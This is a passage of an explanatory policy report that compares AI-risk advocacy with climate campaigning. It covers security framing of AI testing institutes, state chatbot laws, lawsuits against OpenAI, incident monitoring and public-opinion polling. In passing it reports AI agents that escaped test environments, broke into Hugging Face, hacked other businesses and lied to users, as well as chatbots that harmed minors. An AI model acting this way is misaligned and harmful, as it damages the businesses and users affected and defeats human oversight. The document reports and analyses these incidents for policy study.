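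The two presidents' positions are partly compatible. Rivals can warn each other about accidents without agreeing to limit what they build, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hotline after 1963. A warning channel might matter a lot if another group of AI agents escaped, but it would not slow either country down. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writers on climate and conflict also lacked concrete scenarios for years, which left them open to the charge of exaggeration.

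Meanwhile, public figures were again discussing loss of control explicitly. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence far more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, reposted the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, the kind of exceptional measures that officials have avoided.

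### Did the security label lower the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the British renaming as soon as Kyle announced it. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned that "under the banner of security" it might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and declare systems fit before they were ready.

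Khlaaf's objection depends on the difference between security testing and safety engineering. A security tester typically looks for particular ways an attacker could abuse a system. A safety engineer working on aircraft or nuclear reactors has to show that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use before anyone relies on it. An AI model could pass a test for help with nerve agents and still be too unreliable to advise a commander. Khlaaf also thought that the flaws could not be patched easily and that evaluators should be independent of industry partnerships. The British government had announced the new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic to promote economic growth.

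Supporters of the American centre reply that renaming it was better than closing it. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie argued that its core mission was continuing and that this reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. He works for an advocacy group that wanted the centre to survive, but the climate record partly supports his argument. Trump's officials were closing climate programmes in 2025, while the AI testers kept their jobs even though Trump had little interest in regulating the industry.

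They also went on doing useful work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

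Khlaaf's warning was about the British case, but it nonetheless looks stronger now in the American one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November, describes a centre with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director lost his job within days of starting, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

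Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to tell while the results stay private. NIST also lets members of its consortium describe their part in it only in words that NIST supplies, and asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication.

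The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. The AI centre has never had the power to set binding standards, under Biden or Trump, so it did not lose that power because of the security label. The centre used to publish results and could do so again without a new law.

A law might still protect the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the centre depends on the support of whoever runs the Commerce Department, as the CDC's climate programme depended on the health department.

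## How has AI risk been recast as a health issue?

The health case for worrying about advanced AI is much less developed than the security case. Britain's AI testing institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and the American one to the Commerce Department, rather than to health ministries. Health arguments have mostly been about a more immediate problem, the effect of chatbots on children's mental health. Arguments about chatbots and children have led to more binding law than the security case has, in at least eleven American states, some run by Republicans and some by Democrats.

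In May 2023 a group of physicians and public-health researchers, some of them active in the medical movement against nuclear weapons, wrote in *BMJ Global Health* that AI could damage health through mass manipulation, autonomous weapons and unemployment. They also said that a self-improving general AI might threaten human existence, and called for a moratorium on developing one.

The American Psychological Association has concentrated on chatbots. It published a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025 and another that November advising people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified therapist, but neither covered catastrophic risks from AI.

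### Parents, chatbots and state laws

Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. Her phone showed that chatbots from Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, had drawn her into sexual conversations. Her family sued, and the company settled that case and several others in January 2026. KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR investigation, counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots, many involving children.

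Parents like Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, have been the most effective messengers. The retired generals and doctors in the climate campaign vouched for other people's research, but these parents describe what happened to their own children, and opponents cannot easily dismiss them as partisan. Public-health bodies have played a smaller part. North Carolina's Child Fatality Task Force, which studies why children die and advises the state's legislators, voted in 2025 only to keep studying chatbots. It endorsed legislation a year later, after an advocate told members that more than 25 deaths were linked to chatbots, according to PerezUribe Guinassi's *NC lawmakers urged to hold AI chatbot companies accountable*.

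California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, became the model for other states. It covers chatbots that can act as companions. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. This is one of the few provisions in these state laws that involve a health agency.

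Nine more governors signed laws on AI companions in 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors Privacy in 2026* (2026). They include the governors of Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa as well as Washington, Oregon and Hawaii. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that New York's legislature unanimously passed a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. From 1 January 2027, companies in the state may not let chatbots pretend to be human with minors, build emotional dependency or encourage children to keep secrets from their parents. The maximum fine is $25,000 per violation, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026).

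Climate advocates never had agreement like this on health, but legislators secured some of it by letting the industry help write the terms. Colorado's law exempts twelve categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines and those designed mainly for developers. A spokeswoman for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told NPR that the companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could all argue they are exempt. Sean Camacho, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, said legislators had to leave room for ordinary commercial uses.

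NPR also reported, citing an anonymous source, that the non-profit Healthier Colorado had worked on the bill with Google. A Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had been looking for sponsors. Camacho had told Cynthia Montoya she would be invited to give her views on the bill, but legislators introduced it without her input.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills with support from both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 after parents testified about their children's deaths, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Meta Targeted in Bill to Restrict Chatbots for Kids* (2025). The bill would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors.

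| Federal bill | Support | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Unanimous in the Senate Judiciary Committee | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate |
| House package on children's online safety | Passed the House in June with large numbers from both parties | Stalled by differences with the Senate |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version) | Endorsed by 45 attorneys general from both parties | Still a bill |

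MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports the committee vote, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports the House vote. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". The Miami Herald reported that Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, blamed the companies for "stopping us cold in our tracks on the floor". Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

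The parties agree more easily on narrow measures than on broad ones. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen child-safety bills. Many of the narrow ones had support from both parties, but members disagreed on the broader ones about enforcement and whether federal law should override state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Can concern about chatbots lead to concern about catastrophe?

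Campaigners who hope to build concern about AI risk by starting with its more immediate harms can point to the lawsuit that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states sued under their consumer protection laws, accusing the company of hurting children and misleading adults about safety. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is the exception, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

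The complaints went well beyond teenagers, accusing the company of creating "rogue" agents that hacked other businesses and lied to users. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that Arkansas asked its court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. So a Republican official, in a case largely about children, has asked for something close to the moratorium that the doctors wanted in 2023. California's Democratic attorney general sued in November, also alleging that the company made deceptive safety claims and that its models could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

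It is less clear that concern about chatbots made these officials worry about rogue agents. Florida sued OpenAI over harm to users in June, a month before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack probably did more than chatbots to put loss of control into the later complaints. But chatbots had already given state lawyers a defendant and a legal claim to which they could add the new allegations.

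The lawyers also had a model to follow. Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, compared the suits with those over tobacco and opioids, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). In August Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's use of its platforms, in a deal that included almost every state.

Some of the states also argue that OpenAI created a public nuisance by exposing residents to "risks to their health and safety", according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). This is the closest American AI policy has come to the endangerment finding, which turned a claim about health into a legal duty, though here a judge would have to impose the duty on one company at a time. Courts don't always accept the nuisance theory. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid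 judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it held that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. No court has yet ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Thirteen months later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, citing Bloomberg, says the new investigation builds on the earlier inquiry. The commission protects consumers from unfair and deceptive practices, and its officials could ask about both subjects without first agreeing that AI threatens humanity.

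Hawley seems to have held both concerns all along, though he looks like the clearest case of someone moving from one to the other. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed federal licences for advanced models in 2023, two years before his chatbot bill. At a hearing in September 2026 he called for a law making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

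The opposing view is that chatbot laws satisfy the demand for action without addressing the larger danger. Age checks and reminders every three hours won't keep an agent inside its test environment. The climate record gives reason for this worry, since the Pentagon could protect its bases from storms without reducing emissions elsewhere.

The Trump administration's position supports this view. Its officials want to override state AI laws in general but asked Congress to spare those that protect children from harmful chatbots. A member of Congress could therefore vote to protect children while removing state rules on catastrophic risk. Some of the officials suing OpenAI were also careful to limit their demands. John McCuskey, West Virginia's attorney general, said the lawsuits were not meant to hold back AI, which he expected to cure cancer and help the armed forces.

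Other critics think the chatbot measures are a mistake even for children. Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She says many of the nearly 100 state bills copy measures that failed with social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Someone who accepts her argument might well become more sceptical of warnings about catastrophe too, as critics of Al Gore's film became more sceptical of climate science.

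So far, concern about chatbots has helped people who worry about AI catastrophe more in the courts than in legislatures, which have passed laws dealing almost only with companionship. Some members of Congress are addressing catastrophic risk directly. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on it in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

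*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in both Iowa and Kansas in November. Two of the eight lawsuits will therefore soon pass to the other party, which will test how durable the lawsuits are.

### Tracking AI accidents like a disease

Public-health agencies are used to acting on poor data, because early in an epidemic they miss many cases and hear about others late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI accidents and abuses in the same way.

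The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. That number can rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. People who look only at the total will tend to conclude that AI is getting more dangerous when it may only be getting more common.

Abraham and colleagues first correct the count for late reports. They then divide it by some measure of use, such as miles driven, and adjust for media attention. Finally they place each type of incident in one of six phases:

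1. Nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has noticed one.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are growing faster than use, and nothing is controlling them.
4. Cases are steady at a high level, still without effective controls.
5. Cases continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe.
6. Cases are rare because the controls work.

The response changes with each phase, from early-warning monitoring at the start to compulsory reporting and audits later. The approach draws on the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments used phases to decide on restrictions before they had reliable counts.

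The researchers tested it on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. From 2019 to early 2025, the database of press reports never showed more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The phases derived from the two sources agreed in about 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

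Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot assign the phases by itself and that a panel of experts should assign them, using the numbers as one input. They illustrate this by reading the reports themselves and picking out when companies such as Waymo and Cruise expanded or withdrew. This shows that an informed reader can learn something from the database, but not that an independent panel would agree with their reading.

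Their other case was deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. After adjusting 296 incidents for media attention and tool availability, they found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Their full scheme put this period in phase five, but they moved it to phase four because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at its source. The change may be right, but it shows how much the classification depends on who makes the judgement.

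One explanation for the difference between the self-driving car and deepfake cases is who controls the technology. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber could stop its whole fleet, and did. Thousands of people had copied the deepfake tools, so regulators had no single company to contact. By this reasoning, the most capable AI models resemble self-driving cars as long as a few companies run them on their own computers, and deepfakes once anyone can download them.

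This approach might draw people's attention from small accidents to larger ones, because the same records could show agents escaping more often relative to how much companies use them. It works much less well for catastrophe, because epidemiologists learn from repeated cases, and a disaster nobody could recover from would stay in phase one until it happened.

The phases remain a proposal, but some reporting duties are already law. California, for example, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, not its health department. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

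### AI and the next pandemic

The health and catastrophe arguments about AI should meet most easily on biological weapons. If a terrorist used AI to make a contagious virus, doctors would treat the victims, whatever the government called the attack. The 2023 extinction statement listed pandemics alongside nuclear war, and people who lived through Covid-19 already know what a pandemic is.

Yet officials and executives mostly describe this danger as a matter of weapons, and so do people known for their work on health. Bill Gates, whose foundation is one of the world's largest funders of global health, said in September 2026 that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths". He was talking about deaths caused by people with "ill intent". *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) quotes him comparing AI in the wrong hands to a weapon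 more powerful than any before it.

The way people frame the risk affects the remedies they favor. Someone who treats AI-assisted biology as a weapons problem will want to test models and keep dangerous knowledge out of their answers, while someone who treats it as a matter of pandemic preparedness will want earlier detection of new diseases, faster vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. The preparedness measures would help against any outbreak, including a natural one, so a government can justify them to people who doubt that AI adds much to the danger. They also resemble adaptation to climate change, since they limit the damage and put no obligation on the companies that build the models.

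Screening orders for synthetic DNA falls between the two. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA, and a supplier that checks customers and sequences might stop someone from assembling a dangerous virus, with or without advice from AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to make such screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the rules, but his AI plan that July kept the same aim. So the policy has outlasted a change of party, at least on paper. But the condition doesn't bind buyers who use private money.

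The European Union's AI Act defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models partly by their foreseeable effects on public health. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks. The definition also lists public security and fundamental rights, so developers would have much the same duties even if it left health out.

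## Which descriptions of AI risk persuade the public?

Polls in the United States find that majorities of both parties favour regulating AI, so campaigners don't have to begin by convincing voters that there is a problem. Making voters care about it is harder. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

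### Jobs and children come first

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the campaign agency Blue State, Seismic and a European think tank, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know what would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A message that people picked as most compelling and least compelling equally often scored zero.

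Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity) did worst, with existential risk last.

Weapons and mental health were the themes closest to the security and health arguments about climate change, and neither scored highest. But one message lowered the mental health score: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. When asked about children, focus group participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. A health argument may therefore work best when it is about a child.

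Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction does badly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. The researchers took these ideas from studies of other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

This test could only rank messages against each other, like the five-country climate experiment in which people chose between pairs of statements. The top-ranked theme, jobs, may also have no political effect. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

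### Fear, hope and a real incident

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran to test whether warnings about AI change opinions. It was part of her master's degree at Oxford and was funded by Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on reducing existential risk. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or, as a control, no article. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

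The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk most, with 9% rating it extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Roniger thinks its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in AI development.

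She asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing may explain the differences.

In three larger experiments, which Neuroscience News describes, 10,800 people read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The experiments tested the complaint that warnings of doomsday distract people from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing bias. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. So extinction can come last in a ranking of messages and still change the beliefs of people who read about it.

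Conservatives may need different evidence than liberals do. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

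In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping a claim that AI makes people "dumber" and admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Campaigners can't choose when the next incident happens, and it may shock people less.

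Conservatives and liberals both backed the six rules in the script, including a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Roniger noticed something similar among Republicans, who rated the risk higher but supported regulation less. If their objection is to regulators, frightening them further is unlikely to help, and campaigners would do better to name the specific rule they want.

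The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) dealt only with bias. FrameWorks, a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present issues, showed 7,867 Americans either one of 32 short messages or nothing. One message compared AI to an echo of a society in which the powerful have most of the control. Agreement that biased AI causes harm was about 6.5% higher among people who saw this message than in the control group, but less than 2% higher among those who saw a version that left out power.

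FrameWorks published these results in May 2026, but it ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. It also asked about support for policies, but the results it cites for its advice all measure how well people understood AI.

### National security as a reason to test AI

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters through online panels. In one question, 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8% chose no regulation. The wording helped the first option, which promised safeguards against biological weapons and against AI escaping human control, while the second option made users alone responsible for anything illegal.

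The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight. Support was lowest, at 59%, for having the government test the most capable models for national security. Support was 78% on a question that made people choose between two approaches, but the gap means little because the national security question asked about a single proposal. Even among the three single proposals, though, the national security one came last, behind mandatory safety testing before release (71%) and a formal review before release (65%).

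Among Republicans, 65% supported national security testing, compared with 56% of Democrats, so the phrase did appeal more to Republicans, as climate campaigners once hoped it would. But mandatory safety testing had 72% support in each party, which is 7 points higher than the security version among Republicans and 16 points higher among Democrats. The two proposals may have differed in other ways, so the phrase may not explain the whole difference. Still, the poll gives no evidence that "national security" wins over Republicans whom "safety" puts off.

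Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support export controls to keep AI technology from hostile countries (72% to 61%) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). The poll included only about 339 Republicans, so gaps of five or six points could be due to chance.

Appeals to national security may also remind voters of the race with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. Voters who believe AI is dangerous may still oppose slowing it down because they also see danger in falling behind.

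*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier tended to support military AI more, although its researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who fear AI may not want a rival to have it first, or that people who call AI risky may only mean that it is important. The study found a correlation and did not test messages, but campaigners who describe AI as a weapon may lead some listeners to want their own country to build more of it.

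Worry about China can also lead people to support limits. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### How far apart are the parties?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question asked. The October figures below come from two polls. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia by telephone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a national poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

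| View, all in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute, June) | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| The government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia, October) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
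| Against building more data centres for AI (Georgia, October) | 79% | 47% | 32 |

The parties agree most on keeping AI under control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, called this an extremely or very important job for the government. They disagree most about AI data centres. Opponents in Georgia cited environmental harm as one of their main reasons, which may help explain why Democrats were so much more hostile. Nationally, Democrats were also more likely to stress limiting environmental damage, while Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China.

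The gaps between the parties were wider in October than in June, and in between President Trump had come out against slowing AI down. The polls don't establish that the parties are moving apart, as they did on climate change, because the pollsters asked different questions and one of them covered a single state. The best comparison over time is a rough one between two similar questions. When Pew Research Center asked in 2025 whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned. The AI Policy Institute's question a year later found a gap of nine points. Pew would have to repeat its own question to show whether the gap is growing.

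Polls also disagree on whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. The institute asked likely voters whether they were excited or concerned, while AP-NORC asked all adults about the speed of development, so both may be right.

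Polls also differ on whether AI has become a party issue. In September 2026 Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI and that nearly two thirds of voters favoured regulation. A few weeks later, not many people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. A Democratic advantage would help campaigners in the short run, but it would give Republican politicians a reason to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause.

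Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer the best evidence that AI does not have to divide left from right. In December 2025 these two Swedish political scientists surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

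- Their aim was to protect people from harm or to promote innovation.
- Governments or technology companies would write the rules.
- The rules would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. That understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people would have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

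Support for regulation did not differ between left and right. The researchers had expected people on the left to prefer governments over companies as rule-makers, but found no difference there either. They measured ideology by economic views, using three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and they combined results from seven countries. Their finding therefore does not rule out the gap between American parties that the other polls show.

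Trust in government might explain such a gap. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used American survey data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation, though they asked a broader question in more countries. If the American result still holds, support for AI rules could shift whenever a different party takes the presidency, because voters tend to trust a government run by their own party.

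### What the tests left out

Three of these six tests included a security or health message, and four presented some form of opposing argument.

| Test | Security message | Health message | Opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | Mental health | None |
| AI Policy Institute | National security as the purpose of testing | None | A rival option in some questions |
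| Engagious | Export controls on chips, within a longer script | Harm to children, within a longer script | A separate script in praise of AI |
| Roniger | None | None | A summary of both sides, for the pause question only |
| FrameWorks Institute | None | None | None |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | None, though some proposals dealt with war | None | An introduction balancing benefits and risks |

Only Trippenbach and colleagues, therefore, tested both kinds of message separately, and they could only rank them. A better test would describe the same AI rule to everyone and change only the reason given for it, as Bernauer and McGrath did with climate policy.

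Most of the early climate experiments left out opposing arguments. Engagious did test a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants doubted its promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. But the weak claims Engagious lists are all about AI's benefits and don't include the argument that regulation would let China win. That argument seems more persuasive, and a well-funded industry campaign would presumably use it.

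The AI Policy Institute paired many of its proposals with a rival option, a harder test than asking about the proposal alone. In its questions on data centres, support for a ban depended heavily on the rival. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure.

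Several of these studies were run or funded by people who want the public to worry about AI. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. The AI Policy Institute publishes the full wording of its questions, and in 2023 it had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of them, with similar results. But whoever pays for a poll usually influences its questions, and an off switch is easy to support when the question includes no drawbacks. Someone who opposes regulation might ask whether Americans would accept slower medical research in return for more testing, and would probably find majority support for a different position.

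None of the studies shows how opinions on AI affect votes. Roniger asked people whether they meant to read or talk about AI risk, and the effects were small. FrameWorks asked whether a candidate's position on AI would matter to them, but a real candidate also has positions on taxes and immigration. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction about the country is weak evidence of how they would vote themselves.

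Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that campaigners begin with the people most likely to act. They recommend two groups, including the "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people across the five countries. World Guardians vote, sign petitions and tend to think there is too little regulation of AI. They also lean socially progressive and worry about climate change more than average. In the United States, a movement that recruited them first would probably start out on the left.

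## How far does the climate comparison carry over to AI?

People who worry about AI began looking to the climate movement for advice in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the subject prominent. Some admire how patiently climate campaigners built support. Others mainly want to avoid becoming tied to one political party, as the climate movement did.

### What writers on AI have learned from climate change

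The blogger Steve Newman made an early case for copying the climate movement in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (spring 2023). He points out that in 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as now, and oil and car companies opposed any serious action. Campaigners spent decades building organisations that understood policy and knew people in Congress, and much of the detailed work was ready when Democrats finally had the votes for the Inflation Reduction Act. Newman wants AI campaigners to start building such organisations before they agree on what to ask for. He also recommends small early victories, hopeful messages and a "big tent", in which people worried about different AI risks treat each other as allies.

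Decades of preparation helped produce a large law, but Republicans cut short many of its tax credits three years later, which weakens his main example.

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Jeffrey Heninger draws lessons for other movements from the split between the parties over the environment, which he blames partly on environmentalists' choice of allies. He advises movements to seek allies in both parties at once and to keep trying after a split begins. He warns against proposing badly designed bills that then lose, and against taking positions on unrelated issues to please current allies. Heninger thinks AI safety is now about where climate change was in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds. He admits that learning too much from one case is risky.

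Some contributors to AI safety forums take his point about unrelated issues further. They want campaigners to say nothing in public about housing, immigration or the Middle East, because they think each extra opinion drives away people who might have agreed about AI.

That discipline is hard to keep in a broad coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI. He fears that people who understand AI poorly would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and he cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers, a researcher on social movements, is keener on a broad movement, but she says the climate movement's mix of groups worked because they all wanted to slow warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear extinction have no such common aim.

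*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay of 2026 by someone who has spent most of a career trying to get people to care about climate change, offers five lessons:

1. The target of limiting warming to 1.5°C became a cliff edge in people's minds. When 2024 passed it, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Arguments about when human-level AI will arrive may set a similar trap.
2. Campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, so it started late and remains underfunded.
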